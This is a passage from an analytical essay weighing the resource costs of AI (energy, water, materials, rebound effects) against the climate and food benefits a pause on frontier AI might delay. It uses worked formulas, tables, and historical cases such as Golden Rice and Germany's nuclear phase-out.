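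Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a developer has to install 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts or more to supply one gigawatt reliably. The plants expected by 2030 would therefore serve 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand. If the data centres drew 70 per cent of that power and the turbines were 40 per cent efficient, as the IEA assumes when estimating costs, the plants would emit roughly 30 to 60 million tonnes of CO2 a year, plus any methane that leaked from the gas supply. Gas plants can run for decades, so their owners would still have a reason to sell the power if a pause came after the plants were built.

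The IEA's 2025 study put data centres' water consumption at about 560 billion litres a year, including water used to generate their electricity, and projected about 1,200 billion in 2030. De Vries-Gao estimated 313 to 765 billion litres for AI alone in 2025. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, probably because they use different figures for the water consumed per unit of electricity. Even the highest of these figures is about 1 per cent of the 126 billion cubic metres that water companies lose each year.

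Water shortages are local, however, so a global total can hide serious harm. Google's site at Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 3.7 million cubic metres in 2023, nine times what Farm Again's 3,500 farmers in Tamil Nadu save in total. Using that much water may be acceptable beside the Missouri River but not in a dry farming district. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that people in Johor, a Malaysian centre for the industry, protested in February 2026 over the industry's water use.

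Data centres take up little farmland in total. Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, covers about 900 hectares for a planned 2 gigawatts. At that density, all the data centres the IEA expects worldwide by 2030 would fit on about 100,000 hectares, equal to 0.03 per cent of the area of American farms. This estimate excludes power stations and transmission lines, and data centres can still affect the land or water of neighbouring farms.

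The IEA's 2025 study also estimated that data centres would need about half a million tonnes of copper in 2030, around 2 per cent of world demand. Gallium, used in power electronics, is more worrying because data centres could need more than a tenth of the present supply, and China refines nearly all of it. Chipmakers also depend on helium, which has no substitute in making advanced chips. Spencer and Singh report that Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants.

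Wang and colleagues estimated in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone. Using servers for longer and recycling them better could cut AI's waste by 16 to 86 per cent.

### Is the useful AI the AI that uses the energy?

David Rolnick's distinction between useful AI and energy-hungry AI implies that these totals should not be weighed against the savings. Someone who wants better control of a cement kiln does not need a chatbot used by a billion people. The journalist Karen Hao, whom Joshi quotes, compares using the benefits of useful AI to justify energy-hungry AI with using the benefits of bicycles to justify building rockets.

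In slides for a talk, *AI and Climate Change*, Rolnick recommends "some big generative AI" and many small, focused models. One such small model is Galileo, which Rolnick helped to develop for satellite images. It has on the order of a million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with roughly a trillion for the largest chatbots. Rolnick rates the chatbots as no help with satellite images. Standard image models, with about 100 million parameters, help somewhat, but Galileo is more accurate and needs far fewer labelled examples.

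Even when a task calls for a language model, it may not need a large one. *When AI hurts the climate—and when it helps*, by the climate scientist Hayhoe, cites Sasha Luccioni's finding that small language models perform similarly to large ones for many uses, with a fraction of the energy.

The reply is that general models have become useful for the work that produces the savings. Rolnick called language models the "least productive kind of AI" for the climate in an interview for Lowey's *AI tools are spurring climate action but also present a danger* (2024), but that interview predates capable agents. An investor makes the optimistic case in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). There is also some evidence that general models have reached industrial jobs, though not that they save energy there. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across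 economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude. In these records, Claude is used for 12 per cent of machine-tool programmers' tasks, 7 per cent of gas plant operators' tasks and 5 per cent of construction inspectors' tasks.

A single engineering project could easily save more energy than its use of AI consumes. Suppose an engineer building software for a cement kiln gives an AI agent 1,000 jobs that use 50 watt-hours each. The total is 50 kilowatt-hours, less than two days' electricity for an average American home. If the software cuts a large kiln's fuel use by 1 per cent, it saves that much energy in a few minutes.

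Both sides can be right, because general models may save a great deal of energy in a few engineering projects while most of what they consume goes to unrelated work. Rolnick is right that the savings found so far do not justify the whole expansion, but a society that gave up general models might still lose something in energy research.

### Rebound effects

A direct rebound happens when efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. An economy-wide rebound also counts the extra energy used elsewhere, for example when a household spends its petrol savings on a flight. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) defines the economy-wide rebound as the percentage of the expected energy saving that does not occur.

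Take a haulage firm that burns a million litres of diesel a year. (The figures are invented.) AI plans better routes and cuts the fuel needed per delivery by 10 per cent, so the firm expects to save 100,000 litres. Lower prices then bring in 4 per cent more deliveries, and it burns

1,000,000 × 0.90 × 1.04 = 936,000 litres.

It has saved 64,000 of the expected 100,000 litres, so the direct rebound is 36 per cent. If its customers spend their savings on things that take the equivalent of another 30,000 litres to produce, the net saving falls to 34,000 litres and the economy-wide rebound is 66 per cent.

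He and colleagues give the break-even point. If AI cuts energy per unit of output by a fraction *η*, total consumption rises once output grows by more than

*η* ÷ (1 − *η*).

For the haulage firm this is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11 per cent. If deliveries rose by 15 per cent, it would burn 35,000 litres more fuel than before it bought the software.

Estimates of the rebound effect vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* cites long-run figures of about 38 per cent for innovations in the oil industry and 87 per cent for a general efficiency improvement in Spain, neither of which concerns AI. An agricultural specialist in *Expert Assessment* (2025) fears that AI could greatly worsen the Jevons paradox in farming. There is a precedent in Kansas, where Pfeiffer and Lin found in 2014 that farmers with more efficient irrigation equipment pumped more groundwater, partly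 because they switched to crops that need more water.

He and colleagues estimate how full AI adoption would affect American energy use, excluding data centres. Commercial buildings would use slightly less energy, because cheaper heating would not lead firms to add much office space. Factories and freight would use much more energy. The estimated net increase is 2.16 quadrillion British thermal units, or about 630 TWh, more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

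That result depends heavily on assumptions about output. No rebound estimates specific to AI exist for these sectors, so the researchers used wide ranges from other technologies. At the middle of those ranges, AI cuts the energy used per unit of affected factory output by about 17 per cent and increases that output by nearly 60 per cent. An expansion that large would also provide many more goods, some of which people badly need, so a fair assessment would count the benefits of those goods as well as the energy used to make them.

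AI can also raise emissions by making fossil fuels cheaper to extract. *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026) discusses a model in which AI makes both fossil fuels and renewables more productive, and global emissions rise by as much as 1.8 billion tonnes a year, far more than data centres emit. Holly Alpine, who co-authored the model, left Microsoft over its work for oil companies and now campaigns against such contracts. Roberts questions whether the model undercounts AI's help for renewables. But if the result is even roughly right, the increase could cancel the IEA's entire potential saving. A pause on frontier training would also leave most of this increase in place, since oil companies already have the tools.

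### Savings compared with growth

The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of final energy consumption by 2035, while AI-driven economic growth could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent. In the full report, Spencer and Singh put the increase at 0.9 to 2.6 per cent. The two ranges most likely differ because they have different bases. An increase of 6 to 19 exajoules would be about 1 to 4 per cent of the energy that reaches final users, but 0.9 to 2.6 per cent of total energy demand, which also includes losses in power stations. It is therefore safer to compare the estimates in exajoules.

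| Effect in 2035 | Exajoules | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | +3.4 to +5.9 | Equipment shipments and planned projects |
| Energy use from AI-driven growth | +6 to +19 | Exploratory economic model |
| Savings from existing uses of AI | −13.5 | Case studies, if adoption is wide |

These figures would add up to anything from a fall in energy use of about 4 exajoules to a rise of about 11. Spencer and Singh warn against adding them, because they differ in scope and certainty and the savings could cause rebound effects of their own. But the figures do not support a confident claim that AI will reduce the world's energy use. They also do not show that AI will raise emissions, which depend on how clean the energy is. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than growth from AI.

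The growth estimate assumes that AI raises world output by only 1.3 to 3.8 per cent by 2035. Matthew Barnett's case against a pause relies on models in which growth speeds up tenfold or more. AI would then bring far greater benefits, but it could also use far more energy.

### Which pauses would save resources

A pause in training saves electricity only if the chips stand idle, and their owners have little reason to let them. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, according to Spencer and Singh. A kilowatt running all year at the lowest American industrial prices, about $60 per megawatt-hour, costs

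8.76 × $60 ≈ $530.

A company that has spent $40,000 on equipment is unlikely to switch it off to save $530 a year. It will use the equipment to serve more customers instead, as in Gan's model. So if a pause stops training but lets use keep growing, the value of the resources saved by the pause (*R*) is close to zero. A long pause might save more by making investors less willing to pay for new data centres.

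The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would also restrict some research into more efficient AI methods. Existing models might then be less efficient than they would otherwise have become, although higher costs would discourage their use.

The Sanders–Casar bill could reduce consumption much more, because it would outlaw the use of many general models as well as their training. It would also take those models away from the engineer with the cement kiln. Chips could still move to permitted work, so even this bill would save less than the banned models now consume.

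A moratorium on data centres would save electricity most directly. Spencer and Singh expect American data centres' electricity use to rise from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030. Preventing all of that growth would save about 200 TWh a year. At the American grid's recent average emissions rate, that is roughly 75 million tonnes of CO2, or about 0.14 per cent of world emissions. The real saving would be smaller if companies fitted more chips into existing buildings or built abroad. Some of the lost capacity would also have served hospitals, banks and climate models.

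## What a delay would cost

The second premise is that a pause would delay or forfeit much of what AI offers. The 5.4 Gt at the top of Stern and colleagues' range is the saving in a single year, 2035, so it does not directly measure how much would be lost in a pause. That loss depends mostly on what share of the benefit needs stronger models than people already have, which nobody has measured.

### From annual benefits to a total loss

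In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Ord calculates the value of bringing all human progress forward, or delaying it, by a short time. The same method works for a single benefit.

Let *b*(*t*) be AI's annual benefit *t* years after a pause begins. A pause of *d* years holds the benefit at its starting level, *b*(0). Afterwards it rises along the same curve as it would have done, but *d* years late. Compare the two worlds up to some later year *T*. The world that paused spends *d* extra years at the starting level, and misses the last *d* years of the original curve, when the annual benefit is close to *b*(*T*). Everything in between happens in both worlds, only at different dates, so

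loss ≈ *d* × [*b*(*T*) − *b*(0)].

The formula subtracts the starting level because tools already in use would keep working during a pause. It slightly overstates the loss if the benefit is still rising in year *T*. For example, if a saving rises linearly from zero in 2026 to 5.4 Gt in 2035, the formula gives a loss of 5.4 Gt for a one-year pause, while the exact sum over the years is 5.1 Gt.

A potential estimate needs two more corrections. Let *r* be the fraction of the potential that people would really achieve, and *s* the share that needs stronger models. Then

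loss ≈ *d* × *r* × *s* × [*b*(*T*) − *b*(0)].

Here *d* is the delay in the benefits, which can be far shorter than the pause. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably because other companies keep developing AI. Useful capabilities may well be delayed by a similar amount.

The formula also assumes that *T* is the same calendar year in both worlds, which is reasonable for emissions up to 2035 but less obviously so for the whole human future. Ord adds in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that if progress eventually causes humanity's end, bringing progress forward brings the end forward too. Advancing progress by a year would then bring better years sooner but leave humanity with one year fewer, and a delay would add a year instead of taking one away.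 Whether this applies to AI depends on the catastrophe risk, which has little to do with crops or power grids.

### A one-year pause and 5.4 Gt

Take the 5.4 Gt, treat today's savings as zero, and suppose the benefits arrive a year late. If the world achieved the whole potential and all of it needed stronger models, the loss by 2035 would be

1 × 100% × 100% × 5.4 = 5.4 Gt,

or about five weeks of the world's present emissions. If the world achieved a quarter of the potential and a tenth of that needed stronger models, it would be

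1 × 25% × 10% × 5.4 = 0.135 Gt,

which is less than one day's emissions.

The 25 and 10 per cent figures are assumptions. The 25 per cent reflects the weak momentum towards wide adoption. Breaking the estimate down by sector gives a check on the 10 per cent. The savings from electricity and shared cars come mostly from forecasting and matching, which narrow systems already do. Alternative proteins (3.0 Gt) and electric cars with cheaper batteries (0.2 Gt) depend more on discoveries. If a fifth of those 3.2 Gt needed stronger models and none of the other savings did, the share of the total that needed them would be 12 per cent. If half did, it would be 30 per cent.

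A pause might also save emissions. If data centres' emissions double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, as the IEA expects, they must now be about 175 million. If the pause also stopped data-centre growth for a year, the same formula gives a saving of

1 × (0.350 − 0.175) = 0.175 Gt.

That is more than 0.135, so on these assumptions the pause would lower emissions by 0.04 Gt. It would raise them if *r* × *s* exceeded 0.175 ÷ 5.4, or about 3.2 per cent. With a quarter of the potential achieved, that happens when more than 13 per cent of the benefit needs stronger models.

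| Share that needs stronger models | 10% of potential achieved | 25% achieved | 50% achieved | 100% achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.37 |
| 25% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.50 | +1.18 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.50 | +1.18 | +2.53 |
| 100% | +0.37 | +1.18 | +2.53 | +5.23 |

The table gives the net change in emissions by 2035, in Gt, from a one-year pause that also stops data-centre growth. Positive numbers mean the pause does harm. If the pause covered only training and left the chips running, every entry would rise by nearly 0.175 and all would be positive, though some only slightly.

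The result also depends on the estimate of AI's emissions. Stern and colleagues put the increase from data centres and AI at 0.4 to 1.6 Gt a year by 2035, far above the IEA's figure. They assume that grids will emit as much per unit of electricity in 2035 as in 2022, which is probably too pessimistic. With their figures, the pause would lower emissions unless *r* × *s* exceeded 7 to 30 per cent.

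### Farm forecasts

Suppose the number of farmers who get AI weather forecasts rises from 40 million now, roughly what India's programme reached in 2025, to 100 million in 2029. Suppose each gains $5 a year, the bottom of the range in the trials. The annual benefit then rises from $200 million to $500 million. If a pause delayed the whole expansion by a year, farmers would lose

1 × ($500 million − $200 million) = $300 million.

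However, the forecasts come from narrow models that most pauses would leave alone. Assume that half of the expansion really happens and that 5 per cent of its value needs a stronger general model, perhaps to answer farmers' questions in regional languages. The loss falls to

$300 million × 50% × 5% = $7.5 million,

or about 13 cents for each of the 60 million farmers who were due to join.

A badly drafted law could do much more damage. If it also stopped the forecasts that 40 million farmers already get, those farmers would lose another $200 million that year.

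Governments could in principle make up the $7.5 million by sending existing forecasts to another 1.5 million farmers, which would cost about $40,000 at the Indian programme's 2.7 cents per farmer. They could also do this without a pause, so the pause would still have a cost. But since reaching more farmers is so cheap, the lack of a stronger model is probably not what limits the benefit.

### Catching up and falling behind

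Both examples assume that AI's benefits would grow as fast after the pause as they would have without it. They might grow faster for a while, because chips, data and ideas would accumulate during the pause, or more slowly, if investors leave or regulators stay strict. The difference is large for the straight-line climb to 5.4 Gt.

| After a one-year pause, the savings... | Loss by 2035 if *r* and *s* are 100% (Gt) | Loss if *r* is 25% and *s* is 10% (Gt) |
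|---|---|---|
| catch up with the old path within two years | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| grow at the old rate, a year late | 5.1 | 0.13 |
| grow at half the old rate | 14.7 | 0.37 |

Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by an investor worried about AI shares, models something like the last case. An international agency imposes a two-year pause from 2028, and AI then improves at half the rate it would have reached without regulation. When the pause ends in 2030, AI revenue is a little under two years behind the path without a pause. By 2040 it is about five and a half years behind, and an eighth of what it would have been. The immediate fall in the stock market is only slightly larger for a four-year pause (29.6 per cent) than for a one-year pause (27.5 per cent), presumably because most of the fall comes from the slow growth expected afterwards.

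The author admits that some of the assumptions are fairly arbitrary. In the model, AI earns $200 trillion in 2040 if there is no pause, more than the whole world produces today, so the dollar figures are not much use for estimating what farmers or power grids would lose. The model does show that the rules after a pause can matter more than the pause. The author also guesses that imperfect enforcement would slow other high-performance computing by 15 per cent, presumably including weather and climate modelling.

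### Why the share could be large

Bayesian Investor, one of the few people to have estimated *s*, assumes in the central case that half of AI's near-term economic value needs new frontier training runs, with 25 and 80 per cent as alternatives. These figures are guesses about the whole economy. But if even 25 per cent were right for climate uses, and the world achieved a quarter of the potential, a one-year delay would add 0.34 Gt of emissions, nearly twice what stopping data-centre growth would save.

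AI's progress in 2026 is a good reason to take a large share seriously. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Weather models use the same equations, though this result will not improve forecasts. But systems able to solve such problems may also make discoveries in biology or materials science that earlier models could not.

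*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a future in which AI fits a century of technological progress into ten years. A one-year pause during that decade would delay as much progress as ordinarily takes about ten years. Progress would speed up most in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Designing proteins for crops or meat substitutes can be done at least partly this way. Fusion research mostly depends on building and testing reactors, which is slow and expensive.

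Then there are the discoveries that nobody has foreseen. Stern and colleagues considered AI "in its current format and applications", so their 5.4 Gt leaves out whatever later models would add. Suppose a one-year pause has a 3 per cent chance of delaying by a year some battery, fusion design or new crop that would go on to save 5 Gt annually. The expected loss is

3% × 1 × 5 = 0.15 Gt,

which is more than the 0.135 Gt from all the foreseen uses. The 3 per cent is invented, and someone who prefers 0.3 or 30 per cent can get a very different answer. An opponent of a pause can fairly say that leaving the term out amounts to choosing zero.

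Supporters of a pause can also cite the phrase about AI's current format. If the 5.4 Gt requires only AI as it was when Stern and colleagues wrote, then *s* for that estimate is close to zero and even 10 per cent is too high.

### Why it could be small

A better model can help feed people only after somebody builds a product with it and people adopt that product. *What will be left for us to work on?* compares AI to electricity, which people could use only after others had invented appliances. The economist Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that if nobody uses an amazing AI, "it's not going to have an economic impact". The IEA finds that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand.

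People could also do much more with the models they have. MIT Sloan reports on a study which found that AI could already do roughly 50 to 75 per cent of text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard without edits. That is a low standard, and most farm work isn't text, but few organisations have handed over close to half of their paperwork to AI. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, told Knowledge at Wharton that even if AI development stopped today, there would still be ten years of disruption.

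Slow laboratory work, field trials, permits and construction mostly postpone the loss from a pause rather than reduce it, since a wheat designed a year late still reaches farmers a year late. They reduce the loss only where projects are already waiting in a queue. A laboratory with more candidate materials than it can test in ten years loses little if next year's better list is delayed, although that list might have put the best candidate nearer the top. Delaying a better solar farm design also matters little if the farm is waiting for a grid connection, since the design won't shorten the wait.

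Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, include this kind of bottleneck in a model of the American economy up to 2030. In their most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Nearly all of that gain comes from automating existing work. Faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity, because research still depends on physical tasks.

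This suggests that a short pause would prevent few new discoveries before 2030, but it is weaker evidence about the 2030s. Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. They also assume no rapid advance in robots, which could do some of the physical work that slows research.

### What happens if models stop improving

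No one has paused frontier AI development and observed the effects. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, has not seen great analysis of the question, and lists what people could still do with a fixed set of models. They could fine-tune them (give them a little extra training for a particular job), run them more efficiently, reorganise companies around them, and build better harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is ordinary software that calls a model many times, tracks the results and selects the next prompt.

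Scaffolds have produced the clearest evidence so far. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had other AI models write scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its training. By itself, the small model averaged 49 per cent on four tests. With the best scaffold, it scored 100 per cent on a test of reasoning about what other people believe and 80 per cent on a harder test of the same kind. It also beat a much larger model that had no scaffold on all four tests.

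There is a mathematical reason to expect gains like this. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, a harness can carry out computations that no model with a fixed number of layers can do in a single pass. They also trained a second model to imitate a model working inside a harness, and the imitator did significantly worse. So harnesses give a model abilities that such training could not have given it.

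This is encouraging for a small company making irrigation software, because the agent it already uses could get considerably better during a pause. But many of the scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini came from stronger models, and during a pause the most capable models would have no stronger model to provide theirs. The evidence also comes from a test of reasoning about beliefs, which is a very different task from breeding wheat.

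Estimates for the whole economy give a rough sense of scale. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* calculated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US productivity growth over a decade, without further improvement. The company later cut this to 1.0–1.2 points to allow for tasks the AI fails at, and to 0.6–0.8 after counting essential tasks that AI can't speed up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

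At 0.7 points a year, those models would raise output by about 3 per cent in the four years to 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, AI raises American GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent. Comparing the two gives a crude estimate of the share that needs stronger models:

- In the modest scenario it is zero, since existing models could deliver the whole gain.
- In the middle scenario it is nearly two-thirds.
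- In the extreme scenario it is about 90 per cent.

The comparison mixes two methods, and Anthropic's estimate leaves out how slowly people adopt AI, but the comparison still explains much of the disagreement. The more people expect AI to change the economy, the more they should expect to lose from a pause. The share is probably lower for food, energy and materials than for the whole economy, because so much of the work in these fields is physical.

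### What can be made up later

Some of these losses are purely financial. A steelworks that gets better controls a year late has paid for fuel it could have saved, and a government could compensate it, or the farmers who went without a forecast. But governments don't always pay, and money is worth more in a hungry season than after a good harvest.

Greenhouse gases last longer. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of about 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 Gt of CO2. At that rate, 0.135 Gt adds about 0.00006 °C and 5.4 Gt about 0.0024 °C. These figures treat all the emissions as CO2, though part of the saving from meat and dairy is methane, which warms more strongly but mostly leaves the air within a couple of decades. Even warming this small does damage when it affects the whole world. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each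 tonne of CO2 causes $190 of damage, which comes to about $26 billion for 0.135 Gt and $1 trillion for 5.4 Gt.

Countries could offset the extra tonnes of CO2 with deeper cuts later, since a tonne saved in 2040 keeps as much CO2 out of the air as a tonne saved in 2030. But they could not undo the harm from the slightly warmer years in between. Removing CO2 from the air with machines now costs several hundred dollars a tonne, which is more than the estimated damage per tonne.

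Cattle ranching is the main cause of deforestation in the Amazon. If good meat substitutes came a year late, ranchers might clear forest in that year that they would otherwise have left standing. Some of it could be the only home of a plant or insect species, which would then be lost for good.

Faster progress in AI after a pause could not reverse deaths from hunger that happened because of it, and a child who is badly undernourished in the first two years of life may never fully recover. If AI tools in full use would prevent 10,000 deaths from hunger a year, and 5 per cent of that benefit depended on stronger models, a one-year delay would result in about 500 more deaths. The 10,000 and the 5 per cent are invented, because deaths were not measured in any of the trials of farm forecasts.

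## What earlier delays of technology cost and prevented

Nobody can yet measure the losses an AI pause would cause, but economists have estimated the losses from some earlier delays of other technologies. The best-known estimates for food and energy concern Golden Rice and Germany's exit from nuclear power. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the delay.

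### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice is a genetically modified (GM) rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Researchers made a prototype in 1999, and rice breeders expected commercial varieties by 2002. *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026) reports that no country grows it commercially as of 2026.

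Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what ten years of delay had cost India. They started from an earlier study, which found that vitamin A deficiency cost the country about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually through death, blindness and illness. In a pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those years, or 9 per cent. The loss over the decade was therefore

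10 × 204,000 = 2.04 million healthy life-years,

or 1.42 million after discounting at 3 per cent a year. About three-quarters of the health benefit was irreversible, mostly because it came from preventing deaths and blindness.

They then asked how much harm officials must have feared to accept such a loss. In their model, approval brings a known net benefit *N* but may also cause irreversible harm. If officials wait, they eventually learn whether the fear was justified. Waiting is worthwhile when the feared cost exceeds

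*N* × (*μ* + (1 − *q*) × *h*) ÷ (*μ* + *h*),

where *μ* is the discount rate, *q* the probability that the fear is unfounded, and *h* the rate at which the answer arrives. With *N* at $2.76 billion (counting each life-year as only $500), *q* at one half and an expected wait of ten years, the threshold is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year. That is an inference from the delay, since nobody measured what officials feared.

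If officials would learn nothing by waiting, *h* is zero and the threshold rises to *N*. If they expect an answer in about ten years, the threshold falls to 61 per cent of *N*. So a delay is easier to justify when people will learn something from it, and the same is true of a pause in AI research.

### Opposition or technical trouble?

The estimate is weakest in assuming that farmers could have planted Golden Rice in 2002. Stone and Glover found in *Disembedding grain* (2016) that after more than 14 years of work at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, the best Golden Rice varieties still yielded less than the same rice without the added genes. Its developers had not applied for approval there, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*.

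Breeders in India had worse trouble when they bred the trait into Swarna, a very widely grown Indian variety. *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* (Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the plants grew to about half the normal height and yielded 8.3 grams of grain each instead of 23.2. The new genes had landed inside one of the rice's own genes and disrupted the plant's growth hormones. The Philippine institute had run field trials of the same insertion from 2011 to 2013 because it looked the most promising. The original prototype also had only about 1.7 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, compared with up to 37 in later versions.

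Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that regulation caused part of the technical trouble. Because regulators approve each insertion separately, at great expense, developers bred from one at a time instead of testing many in parallel. This is a good point, since a team that could cheaply test several insertions would probably have dropped the damaged one sooner. But the loss should exclude any years that breeding would have taken anyway. If a good Indian variety could not have been ready before 2010, only two of the ten years count, and the loss falls to about 0.4 million life-years.

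The cause of the more recent delay in the Philippines is clearer. The government allowed commercial growing in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the environmental effects, according to the government's rice research institute, PhilRice (2024). Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ruling still applied that December, while Filipino farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of GM maize.

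However, the Philippines had other ways to reduce vitamin A deficiency. Stone and Glover report that the share of children affected fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, after the country introduced supplements, fortified foods and nutrition education. Olvera estimates that if all Philippine rice were Golden Rice, it would save about 130 children a year, compared with 10,400 in India. So opponents most clearly caused the delay in a country where Golden Rice would have saved relatively few children. In India, where the potential loss is largest, it is much less clear that a usable variety was ready.

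Olvera's total for eleven countries from 2006 to 2024 is about 106,000 dead children, and the estimate blames a campaign led by Greenpeace for all of them. It assumes that the current version was ready by 2005 and that 65 per cent of the beta-carotene survives storage. Olvera also lists a measurement of only about 13 per cent after ten weeks. Since the model raises the vitamin dose to the power of 0.6, using that figure would multiply the deaths by

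(0.13 ÷ 0.65)^0.6 ≈ 0.38,

which leaves about 40,000. That is still a terrible number, if the rice really could have been ready so early.

### GM crops in Africa and Europe

In 2017 Wesseler, Zilberman and two colleagues made similar estimates for Africa. Insect-resistant maize could in theory have saved 440 to 4,000 lives in Kenya if farmers had adopted it in 2006, and a disease-resistant banana could have saved 500 to 5,500 in Uganda if adopted in 2007. In Nigeria, they expected a one-year delay of an insect-resistant cowpea to lead to 100 to 3,000 deaths. The ranges are very wide because it is hard to estimate how many deaths a better harvest prevents.

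Kenya's government banned imports of GM food in November 2012, soon after a French study reported tumours in rats fed on GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the government did not lift the ban until October 2022, and court cases then delayed the change. A restriction can therefore stay in place long after the evidence that prompted it has been discredited.

The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, because several member states blocked approvals until stricter rules on labelling and traceability were in place. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens estimated in 2004 that the EU was forgoing about €169 million a year by not growing herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. They concluded that the moratorium was still justified if the average household valued avoiding possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more, which is a low threshold. Europeans also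 had plenty of conventional sugar during the moratorium.

Europe also gained better evidence about GM crops in those years. British researchers grew GM and conventional crops side by side on farms across the country. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds and insects in the herbicide-tolerant beet and oilseed rape than in the conventional crops, but more in the herbicide-tolerant maize. The differences came from how farmers used weedkiller on each crop. The evidence did not lead to much planting, and EU farmers still grow only one GM crop, a maize that the EU approved in 1998.

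### Germany's nuclear exit

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium, suspending its plan to extend the lives of its nuclear plants and taking eight older reactors offline for testing. The government's reactor safety experts reviewed the plants during the moratorium and found them better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. By the end of May, the government had still decided to close those eight reactors permanently and phase out the rest. The last reactors shut in April 2023.

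Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the phase-out cost $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They used a machine-learning model and hourly data on electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power plants to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closed reactors. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. ASME's *The Unintended Consequences of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* puts deaths from power plant pollution at 8,550 a year with the phase-out and 7,407 without, a difference of about 1,100.

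In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost to €3–8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile.

Germany's exit from nuclear power did harm even though renewable power grew by more than enough to fill the gap. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains that if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar power would have displaced coal instead, and Germany would have burned a third less coal for electricity. Grist also quotes the energy researcher Mark Delucchi, who objects that everyone already knew coal was worse than nuclear power, and that the more important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run.

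Other estimates of the phase-out's harm depend heavily on the counterfactual. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) estimates 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of CO2e. The environmental campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of CO2, assuming that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost power up to 2023. WePlanet's figures are both about four times as high, which suggests that the estimates differ almost entirely because of how much extra coal Germany is assumed to have burned, rather than how deadly coal is assumed to be.

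How much of this the 2011 decision caused also depends on the baseline. A previous government had already planned to close every reactor by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government extended that deadline shortly before Fukushima. Compared with the older plan, the 2011 decision brought some closures forward by a few years.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974, prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. The pause was voluntary and ended about seven months later, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. Other molecular biology research continued during the pause.

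The pause in recombinant DNA research did little harm and produced useful knowledge. Biologists bred weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, and later experiments showed that the main fears were exaggerated. The American government issued strict rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years.

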